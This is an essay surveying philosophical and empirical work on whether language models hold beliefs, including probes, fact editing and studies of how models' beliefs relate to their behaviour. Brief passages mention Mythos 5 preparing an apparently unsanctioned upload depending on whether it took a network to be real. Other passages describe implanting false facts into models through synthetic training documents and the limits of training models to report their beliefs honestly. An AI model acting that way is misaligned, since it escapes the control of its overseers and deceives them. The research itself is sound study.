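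A different prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. The researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim without convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement probably changed what the model believed about itself, whereas the spy story only gave it a role to play. Both prompts produced false claims, and the researchers could tell the two cases apart only by inviting the model to abandon the claim and seeing how readily it did.

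### Words measured against the world

The best-known argument that a language model doesn't believe what it says is by Murray Shanahan, who later proposed the role-play view of chatbots. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then puts the same question to a simple chatbot. Both answer "Burundi". Bob, however, could look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or argue the point with Alice. The chatbot is built on a bare language model, which can do none of this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

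1. Nothing counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from the world.
2. A bare language model has no access to anything outside the text against which its words could be measured, and no other test of truth, such as agreement with other speakers.
3. So a bare language model doesn't believe what it says, though it may encode knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

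Shanahan adds that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, a model may predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

One reply is that a network might develop something like beliefs because they help it predict text. Shanahan answers that its internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This seems too strong. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it learned to track the board those moves were about. The weights of an ordinary language model also reflect evidence about the world indirectly, because many of the people who wrote its training text had observed the world themselves. But the model receives no more of this evidence after training ends,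 and a bare model can't gather more on its own. The requirement about updating therefore still holds.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argues that the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that change what they do after finding something out. A person can go over to a pot, look in, and report whether it is full of water. A simple chatbot can't, so we should use the word for it only with caveats. Many readers took Shanahan to be saying that a chatbot couldn't possibly have beliefs because it is "just" a next-token predictor. Shanahan rejects that reading, since the claim is about when it is appropriate to use the word.

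The caveats matter less as engineers add capabilities. Shanahan allowed in a 2022 paper that the intentional stance becomes more compelling when a system regularly consults outside sources, though only for the whole system and not for the language model inside it. Vision is of limited help, because a model that outputs "this is a picture of a dog" may be responding to a kennel, if dogs and kennels usually appeared together in its training pictures. A body doesn't remove the need for caution either. In the SayCan robot, a language model scored possible actions for usefulness, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which were feasible. Shanahan thought a user might fairly say that the robot knew there was a cup nearby, but that an engineer might hesitate to say it understood the situation.

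### Agents that can go and look

Current agents have much of what Shanahan's imaginary chatbot, BOT, lacked. A coding agent that blames a bug on one function, runs the tests, sees them fail and then blames another has in effect checked a belief against the world and revised it. Some designs make the updating explicit. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web to estimate the probability of a future event. Each time the agent calls a tool, its language model writes a new probability and a summary of the evidence in a field named "updated_belief".

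One version of the agent throws away its older search results and reasoning and keeps only the latest observation and the written belief, so whatever it learned earlier can affect its forecast only through that written record. McDermott would have objected to the field's name, but the field would still do much of what a belief does if it were called G1073.

The agent in *EvoBelief* (2026) has fixed weights and keeps two records outside the model. One holds what it currently takes to be true about the situation and starts over each episode. The other holds what it has learned about how its surroundings respond to actions. Since Shanahan's condition applies to the whole system, the fixed weights shouldn't matter as long as the records change and the agent acts on them.

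The harder requirement is that agents update *appropriately*. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks may keep relying on an outdated picture of their surroundings, and proposes having them probe the environment as part of planning. They then have to decide which beliefs to check and when. Mythos 5 failed in a different way. Signs of a real network changed what it wrote much more than what it did. Agents seem to meet Shanahan's condition for things they can and do check, such as the contents of a file, but not for most other things they say. An agent's remark about Burundi, for example, may be no better connected to the country than BOT's was.

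Tools also give an observer some evidence of what a model believes, because a model that has them can do things that conflict with what it says. Smith and colleagues point out that beliefs, desires and actions form a triad, so that anyone who knows two can make a reasonable guess at the third. An animal's desires are usually easy to guess, since most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. Nobody is sure what a chatbot desires, and its only actions are more words. If it contradicts itself, there may be nothing to show which statement it believes.

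### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can also supply the missing desires, as Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder do in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the September 2026 study that tests whether a single belief can predict a model's answers. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no fact and told the models what was at stake. The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In one, the model used data on real people to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a given player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average response.

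The researchers collected 16 outputs for each case. Three were estimates of how likely the fact was, given as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 were decisions. One answered a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 answered questions that presented four levels of risk in three ways each. For example, one level could be presented as a rule to screen if the probability of disease is at least a third, as a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless screening, or as a bet on the disease that wins two points or loses one. Anyone who wants only the best expected result should act at the same probability threshold in all three.

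The hypothesis is that one number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief in that case, underlies all 16 outputs. Without further conditions this would be empty, because the digits of $z$ could simply list the 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore restrict how $z$ may relate to behaviour. The probability of the action must always rise with $z$, along a simple curve with two adjustable constants for each question. The probabilities a model states must scatter around $z$, which fixes its scale. Once $z$ is given, the remaining variation in the 16 outputs must be independent, so $z$ has to account for everything they have in common.

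They estimated the curves from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance. Predictions were much worse for weaker models, and the scores broadly followed general capability across the nine models, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

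So far the observer had seen the same kinds of question before. A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question that played no part in the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for every way of stating the risk:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}\,z - \text{logit}\,\tau]$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The threshold $\tau$ is the probability above which the instructions make acting worthwhile, $\alpha$ is a general tendency to act, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the choice depends on whether the belief is above the threshold.

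Suppose a model's belief is $z = 0.6$, the threshold is $\tau = 1/3$ and there is no general lean, so $\alpha = 0$. The odds of 0.6 are 1.5 and the odds of 1/3 are 0.5. Their ratio is 3, so the odds of acting are $3^\beta$. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 4, they are 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, they are about 1.7 to 1, a probability of about 0.63.

If the belief drops to 0.2, below the threshold, the system with a $\beta$ of 4 acts only about 6% of the time, whereas the one with a $\beta$ of 0.5 still acts about 41% of the time. Both correctly favour not acting, but in the first system the belief almost determines the action. "It ordered the test because it thought the disease was likely" explains that system's choice and implies that it wouldn't have ordered the test if it had thought otherwise. For the second system, the same explanation leaves out most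 of what determined the choice. In either case, the system has to act on the belief for it to explain the choice, but the belief doesn't have to be correct.

For the most capable models, the formula's predictions stayed highly accurate when the researchers fitted it to two ways of stating the risk and tested it on the third, when they did the same with domains, and when they changed both at once. It still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Its accuracy fell much more with weaker models. In the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

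Every prompt included an instruction to reason in writing before answering, so a strong model might work out a probability on the page and then apply the rule it had just read. This wouldn't trouble an interpretationist, but it leaves open whether the model had the belief before it reasoned. Smolin and Wilder tested this with two of the models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B. For each of 30 cases per domain, they generated five separate pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So these models largely settled on a probability as they wrote, and it differed from run to run.

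### Beliefs that move with the stakes

Wilder also worked on *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which had less flattering results. It tested six small models, the kind a hospital might run on its own computers, on 200 cases from 20 public datasets. Each model first gave a probability based on the evidence alone. In a fresh conversation, it received the same evidence with a decision to make, and had to state its probability again along with its choice.

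One case concerns a student who has passed none of nine courses. If unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, a model should offer support when it puts the probability of dropping out above $100/(100+1000)$, or about 0.09. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. The stated probabilities also shifted when the stakes were introduced, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance variation would explain, although nothing else in the case had changed.

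A person whose estimate of a patient's risk rose with the price of treatment would seem to be reasoning badly, or perhaps to have no firm estimate. It is hard to say which is true of the models. Writing out the reasoning helped three of the six a great deal, and only 5% to 8% of their choices then went against the stated belief. This suggests that the models often had a belief but hadn't calculated which choice followed from it.

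Some framing effects are compatible with belief. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the action was a bet, while the strongest models showed little of this effect. Someone who dislikes gambling does the same without changing their mind about the odds. A single $z$ could sometimes still explain the weaker models' answers if each wording had its own threshold for acting, so these models may have had usable beliefs but followed instructions poorly.

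Conversely, a model's choices can stay the same while the probabilities it states change. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tests whether a system called Jev changes its answers when a prompt describes the same consequences as losses instead of gains, which often makes people more willing to take risks. In one version of the task, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses, whatever the wording, but the probabilities it gave alongside those choices shifted strongly, which a test that recorded only the choices would have missed.

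### What a model's confidence would be

Many researchers treat such numbers as measures of a model's confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what this means and whether the methods could work. They argue that researchers usually mean it literally. For instance, researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

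The simplest method is to ask, but one reply is only one of several numbers the model might have given. Researchers can instead ask a hundred times who directed *Fight Club* and take the share of replies that name David Fincher. The trouble is that this share depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The software divides the network's raw score $x_k$ for each token by the temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

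$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and gives "Yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would give "Yes" 90% of the time at 0.5 and about 63% of the time at 2. The network is the same in each case, so these percentages can't all be its confidence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect how sure the model is.

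Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the sampling, but it gives the probabilities of words rather than a credence in a proposition. A model can agree by saying "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so perhaps one should add up the probabilities of these words and divide by the total for agreeing and disagreeing words. But "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

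Smolin and Wilder's method answers part of this, because it treats each output as a noisy sign of $z$ rather than as the belief itself. It also gives a reason to trust what the best models say about their confidence, because these statements predict their decisions. But the credences Keeling and Street have in mind are states of the same kind as human credences, and they help to cause behaviour. A number fitted to a model's answers is closer to what many economists mean by a credence, which is whatever makes sense of an agent's choices. More accurate predictions wouldn't show that the number measures a cause of behaviour. Testing that would require changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

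### Training a model on reactions

A team led by psychiatrists and biomedical engineers tried something similar with a very different sort of belief. In Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, a person's reactions grow out of core beliefs about the self. A deep belief that one is incapable, for example, affects what a person thinks when a bus is late, what they notice and how they explain events, and it makes them give up sooner. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model only on the immediate thoughts would also produce the rest of this pattern.

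They used six core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they had about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday situations, almost none of which contained a word naming the belief. They trained six versions of each of ten models, one per belief. They then gave each version a questionnaire about matters such as coping, memory and the causes of events, in which it chose between six replies, one for each belief.

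On kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, the versions chose their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the rate was about 17%. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations didn't have this effect. Only training on the belief in being unlovable raised choices of a different belief, "worthless", more than choices of the trained one. Clinicians who sorted the replies also had trouble telling these two beliefs apart.

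The effect also appeared in tasks unrelated to feelings. In the main tests, versions trained on "incapable" reactions were about 7 to 16 percentage points more likely than "capable" versions to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. They knew as much as the "capable" versions, since both answered about the same number of questions correctly when the researchers removed that option. Among the questions both had answered correctly without the option, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often when it was available.

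Two parts of Beck's theory didn't hold for the models. The theory arranges thoughts in levels with the core belief at the bottom, but the shifts were about equally large at every level, and training at different levels didn't show the belief spreading in any particular direction. The belief also had no stronger effect in the situations it was about. A person who feels incapable should feel it more before an exam than at a party, but the models chose the trained replies almost regardless of the situation. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening, the shift in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

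There are other reasons to doubt that the models had acquired a belief about themselves. Their judgements of other people changed by similar amounts, even their judgements of Jordan, a person who never appeared in training. The team also didn't test how the models responded to contrary evidence, which matters most on Shanahan's account. Wu and colleagues say they use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as the theory says a belief does. Perhaps the models had learned from human writing how a person who talks like this tends to continue, and did the same. That would explain the unnecessary "I don't know" just as well as a belief would.

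### The three tests applied to belief

An explanation that uses a mental word should predict new behaviour better than a good description without it. One could describe a model's answers to Smolin and Wilder's questions without mentioning belief, by listing how it tends to respond to each kind of prompt, but the list would not predict its response to a new kind. In the strongest models, a belief inferred from other answers did predict those responses. This is good evidence for using the word, but the experiment covered only single decisions about a yes-or-no fact, and the prompts stated the payoffs. Nobody had told Mythos 5 how much a harmless upload was worth or how bad a real one would be, so a belief about the network predicted much less about its behaviour.

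The particular belief helps explain the changes in Wu's models even after accounting for the obvious alternative, that training made them gloomy or cheerful. When the team predicted the changes in a model they had left out, general mood alone accounted for about 30% of the variation. Adding the particular belief raised this to 40%, and the belief then had about twice as much weight as general mood.

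The word "belief" should also help engineers find what to change. The experiment by Yamin and colleagues is the most instructive here because it separates unstable beliefs from failures to act on them, which look alike from outside. They trained the small models on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the choice that followed from it. Training on bare answers cut the unexplained movement in stated beliefs to between 2 and 12 points, and contradictory choices became less common in every model. But when the stakes came in a form unlike any in training, these models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases. Keeping a belief steady was easier than teaching a model to act on it in unfamiliar terms.

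Many of the conclusions we would draw about a person still don't apply to a model. If a colleague gives a 70% chance that a file is unused, we expect roughly the same answer later that day, but another run of the same model may reason its way to a different figure. We also expect a colleague to notice when she lacks the information to decide, but a model may not. When Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both of the costs in a problem with irrelevant details, untrained models answering without written reasoning correctly identified what they had been given in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training on answers alone raised this to at least 85%.

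Hullman gives a more serious example, in which a suicidal person talks to a chatbot that speaks as though it fully understands their situation and knows what is best for them. Treating the chatbot as having beliefs about the person may well help a programmer predict its next reply, but that gives the person no reason to assume that the chatbot has understood. When an agent says a file is safe to delete, the user can at least check the log to see whether the agent ever opened the file.

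## Belief as a state inside the network

Smolin and Wilder inferred a number from a model's answers, and that number predicts many of the model's other answers whether or not anything inside the model matches it. Representationalists think belief also requires the right kind of internal state, and some philosophers have argued that brains and networks may contain no such states.

### The case against beliefs

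In 1981, Paul Churchland argued for eliminativism about people's beliefs. He said that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how infants learn, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fits badly with neuroscience. He concluded that a better theory, one without beliefs, would probably replace it.

But a poor theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concludes that his planets don't exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, therefore looked for a property that beliefs must have if folk psychology is even roughly right, and that a certain kind of neural network lacks. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls theirs the most widely debated argument from such networks to eliminativism.

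They named the property propositional modularity, meaning that beliefs are functionally discrete, have contents, and have effects of their own. Beliefs are discrete in that a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Their separate effects matter when several beliefs could lead to the same conclusion. Inspector Clouseau, for instance, might know that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train, and also that the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he inferred it from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

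Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network had done more than memorise the 16 sentences, since it also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training. But no part of it stored any single sentence, because each answer depended on many weights, each of which also contributed to many other answers.

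They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, so nobody could point to the part that held the extra belief. Nor could they find anything in the weights that the two networks shared and that would make both of them believers that dogs have fur. The argument is:

1. Beliefs, as folk psychology understands them, are separate states with their own contents and effects.
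2. Networks that store information in this distributed way contain no such states.
3. So if human minds are networks of this kind, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional claim. They pointed out that someone who is certain that people have beliefs can conclude instead that minds aren't such networks. That reply isn't available for a language model, which certainly is a network, but the argument applies only if it is the right kind of network. Ramsey and colleagues required that information be spread widely through the weights, that single hidden units have no natural interpretation, and that the network itself be the psychological account, not just the machinery that carries out some higher-level process.

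An interpretationist will reject the claim that beliefs must be separate states. A representationalist can't dismiss the 1990 argument so easily, but a distinction in Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) weakens it. The paper separates dispositional beliefs, which people keep even when asleep, from the judgements they are actively making. In a network, the weights would hold the dispositional beliefs and the activations would hold the judgements. The 1990 argument is mostly about what the weights store. A network could store its facts without keeping them separate and still form a separate, readable judgement each time it used one.

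### Editing a single fact

If beliefs are discrete, it should be possible to do to a model what the nap did to Henry. The best-known attempt, which Chalmers discusses, is by Meng and colleagues, who gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and got "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. Restoring the last layer did so, as expected, because the answer comes from that layer. Among the other activations, certain ones in a middle layer mattered most.

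Meng and colleagues treated part of that layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k$, the key, stands for the subject of the sentence, and multiplying it by a matrix of weights $W$ gives another list $v$, which carries what the model associates with that subject. To attach a new value $v^*$ to the Eiffel Tower's key $k^*$, one can replace $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,{k^*}^{\top}}{{k^*}^{\top}k^*}$$

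(The full method also corrects for the keys the layer usually receives.) The new matrix gives exactly $v^*$ for the tower. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^* \cdot k}{k^* \cdot k^*}$$

If a subject's key has no overlap with the tower's, the edit doesn't affect it, but if the overlap is a tenth, a tenth of the change carries over to that subject. An edit can therefore be confined to one subject only to the extent that the network already keeps the keys of different subjects separate.

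An edited model said that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and also advised people who wanted to see it to fly to Rome, so the edit did more than swap one word. But Chalmers notes that later work found such edits fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. The method also seemed more sensitive to words than to concepts, since the model handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. The formula helps explain the failure with Rome, because a sentence that starts from Rome presents a different key. Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could make the connection given either the tower or the city. The edit seems to have changed something more like an association that runs from a name to a city.

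Slocum and colleagues (2025) asked in *Believe It or Not* how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted. They counted a belief as deep if the model used it in reasoning several steps removed from the fact, maintained it when challenged, and represented it much as it represents facts it learned normally. Facts given in a prompt or edited directly into the weights did poorly. Training the model on many machine-written documents that treated the fact as true often worked, but facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

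This result is a problem for both sides. The implanted facts behaved like beliefs, which no one should expect if the system has nothing like beliefs. But the method that worked was the least targeted one. Critics of the 1990 networks had complained that they needed retraining to learn anything new, whereas one can tell Henry where the keys are. One can also tell a language model something by putting it in the context, but Slocum and colleagues found that facts supplied this way don't become deeply embedded.

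### How separable the neurons are

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a block of units called neurons. A neuron computes one number from the activations it receives, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

Ramsey and colleagues assumed that single hidden units would mean nothing on their own, and many interpretability researchers came to agree. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore began training separate networks to split activations into cleaner features.

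In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that this was largely a mistake. The essay reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to growth, in which a neuron's original job extends to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

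Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's workings as the specially trained features did. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had software agents write short descriptions of the neurons in one model. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, though the comparison was with random text.

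But none of these neurons is a belief, because a neuron that stands for Colorado doesn't represent a claim about Colorado. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from an Anthropic research programme. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in response to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong, however, usually required changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to that fact.

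Language models don't meet all of the conditions in the 1990 argument. Their facts are distributed, but their hidden units often have a natural interpretation. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which stored item had produced a network's answer. If researchers can switch off one interpretable path and see whether the network still gives the same answer, the question does make sense, though often several paths will have contributed. Folk psychology already allows for that, since Clouseau may have relied on both his belief about the hotel and his belief about the train.

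The number of neurons involved is still very large. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they studied raised prediction error by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep to stay within it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. An explanation that lists 286,000 neurons may be complete, but a person could not use it the way they would use "Clouseau knew that the hotel was closed".

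### Four conditions on a belief representation

If each fact is spread over many neurons, it may be more promising to look for something the facts share, such as how a model marks a sentence as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

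Accuracy requires the candidate states to be true on subjects where we would expect the system to have true beliefs. A model trained on encyclopedias, for example, should be right about capital cities. Coherence requires the states to fit together. If a model represents "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as true, it should represent the denial as false. Herrmann and Levinstein think accuracy and coherence are not enough, even when a probe performs well. They expect many structures in a network to be roughly coherent by chance, and a state that is accurate on one set of sentences may represent something different on another.

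Uniformity requires the same kind of representation to work across different subjects. It comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be partly uniform. If researchers find a highly uniform representation, they can use it to read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they don't know themselves. The use condition requires that the model typically draw on the state when it produces output. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that these conditions, especially uniformity, are stricter than those in some popular accounts of belief.

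People most often forget the condition that the network must use the state. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models' activations place historical events roughly in order along a line. Williams points out that such matches are easy to find, so this one doesn't by itself show that the model represents when things happened. The match might be a coincidence, or the activations might reflect something else that runs parallel to dates, such as changes in vocabulary between periods.

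Williams draws a comparison with rats. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other. In several models of how rats plan routes, the rat searches this network for the shortest way to a goal. If so, the network's accuracy as a map helps explain the rat's success, because a less accurate map would produce worse routes. Anyone who claims that an AI model has beliefs about dates has to show something similar.

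### Reading truth off activations

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They run each one through the model and record the activations $h$ at a chosen layer. A simple probe then computes

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the list of numbers $w$ and the constant $b$ until the results match the labels. The model doesn't change, and the probe receives only the model's activations, not the sentences. One can picture $w$ as a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe measures how far a sentence's activations lie along that direction, and the researchers check whether this measurement still separates true from false in sentences that weren't used in training.

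*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, by the philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, describes an early probe for truth that Azaria and Mitchell trained on affirmative sentences. The probe did well on similar sentences but failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on negated ones. So it was not detecting truth in general, since a system that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.

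Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests what went wrong. They found two relevant directions where earlier researchers had looked for one. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction that reverses under negation. If every training sentence is affirmative, $p$ is always 1 and the probe can't tell the two directions apart. It might settle on their sum.

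Suppose the directions are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2. Relative to the average, a true affirmative sentence scores $1 + 4 = 5$ and a false one scores $-5$, so the probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly. But a true negated sentence scores $1 - 4 = -3$ and a false one scores 3, so the probe misclassifies every negated sentence. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can isolate $t_G$, and Bürger and colleagues found that $t_G$ generalises to new statements and unseen topics.

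Marks and Tegmark also found a clear direction for truth in sufficiently large models, and by intervening on a model's activations they could make it treat a true statement as false, or the reverse. This is good evidence for accuracy and uniformity, and some evidence for use, though Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence on use unclear. To establish use, one would want evidence that the state guides what the model does in ordinary work, as well as how it labels a statement.

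The directions may not be stable either. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen et al., 2026) found that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse, chiefly if the conversation was about that subject. A person who changes position during an argument may have been persuaded or may just be playing along. The readings alone don't distinguish these cases in a model, just as Gemini's words didn't when it spoke as a secret agent.

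Another problem is that researchers choose the labels. In Othello-GPT, probes that classified squares as black or white gave very different results from probes that classified them relative to the player whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede worry that "true" may be a similar choice. A probe trained on the same sentences would do about as well if the model tracked what is reasonable, or what experts widely believe. To separate these possibilities, researchers need sentences on which they differ, such as sentences about a file the model has just read that contradicts expert opinion.

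### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers thinks this research should aim for what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour by its propositional attitudes. Finding out which concepts are active isn't enough, because *kill* and *humans* would be active whether a system represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because it matters whether the system believes, for example, that banks often refuse loans to some group or has this as a goal.

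He proposes a thought log, a second system that would take the facts about a model's computation and list the model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. The log would have to keep to active or important attitudes, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also has endless trivial beliefs, such as that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. An extended version would record the reasons for each attitude, which would settle whether Clouseau relied on the hotel or the train.

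*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about weather reports, and its developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not of sunshine. An honest system would say what it believes about the sunshine, while another might say whatever the developers would judge to be true. If the two systems give the same answers throughout training, the feedback can't favour the honest one. Such training may still often work, but the theorem gives developers a reason to want evidence from inside the network.

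No existing method comes close to a full log. Probes need labelled examples and usually test one proposition at a time. Feng and colleagues went a little further in a miniature world of people and countries. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had bound to which country. Together, the probes let them read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Features found by unmixing activations don't need labels, but they mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. Nobody has a general way to read goals. A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, but it is often inaccurate about why the model did something and leaves much out.

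*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), a more recent paper from Anthropic, describes a technique that shows which concepts a model is poised to put into words at any point, including ones that never appear in its output. Like Chalmers's log, this record runs alongside the model's work and isn't limited to a few questions chosen in advance. But a list of concepts lacks the structure of a thought. If "fake" and "network" had appeared on such a list while Mythos 5 prepared its upload, they would not show whether the model believed that the network was fake or was only considering the possibility.

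Chalmers also answers the eliminativist. He agrees that "belief" and "desire" may be crude categories, and he would let researchers refine them into what he calls generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind, so a thermostat would have some. He denies that a system must be built around beliefs to have them, since people would still explain one another by their beliefs even if their brains turned out to be distributed networks. This gives up much of what Ramsey and colleagues took folk psychology to claim, but that seems acceptable if researchers can still use the refined attitudes to predict what a system will do.

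### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede's main objection to probes is that even a very good one might not be detecting beliefs. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lorry driver carrying passengers and a heavy load may believe that an old bridge will hold, but accept for this trip that it won't and take the longer road. If the lorry were empty, the driver would cross. The driver's belief is the same in both cases and would change only with evidence about the bridge, but what the driver accepts depends on what is at stake.

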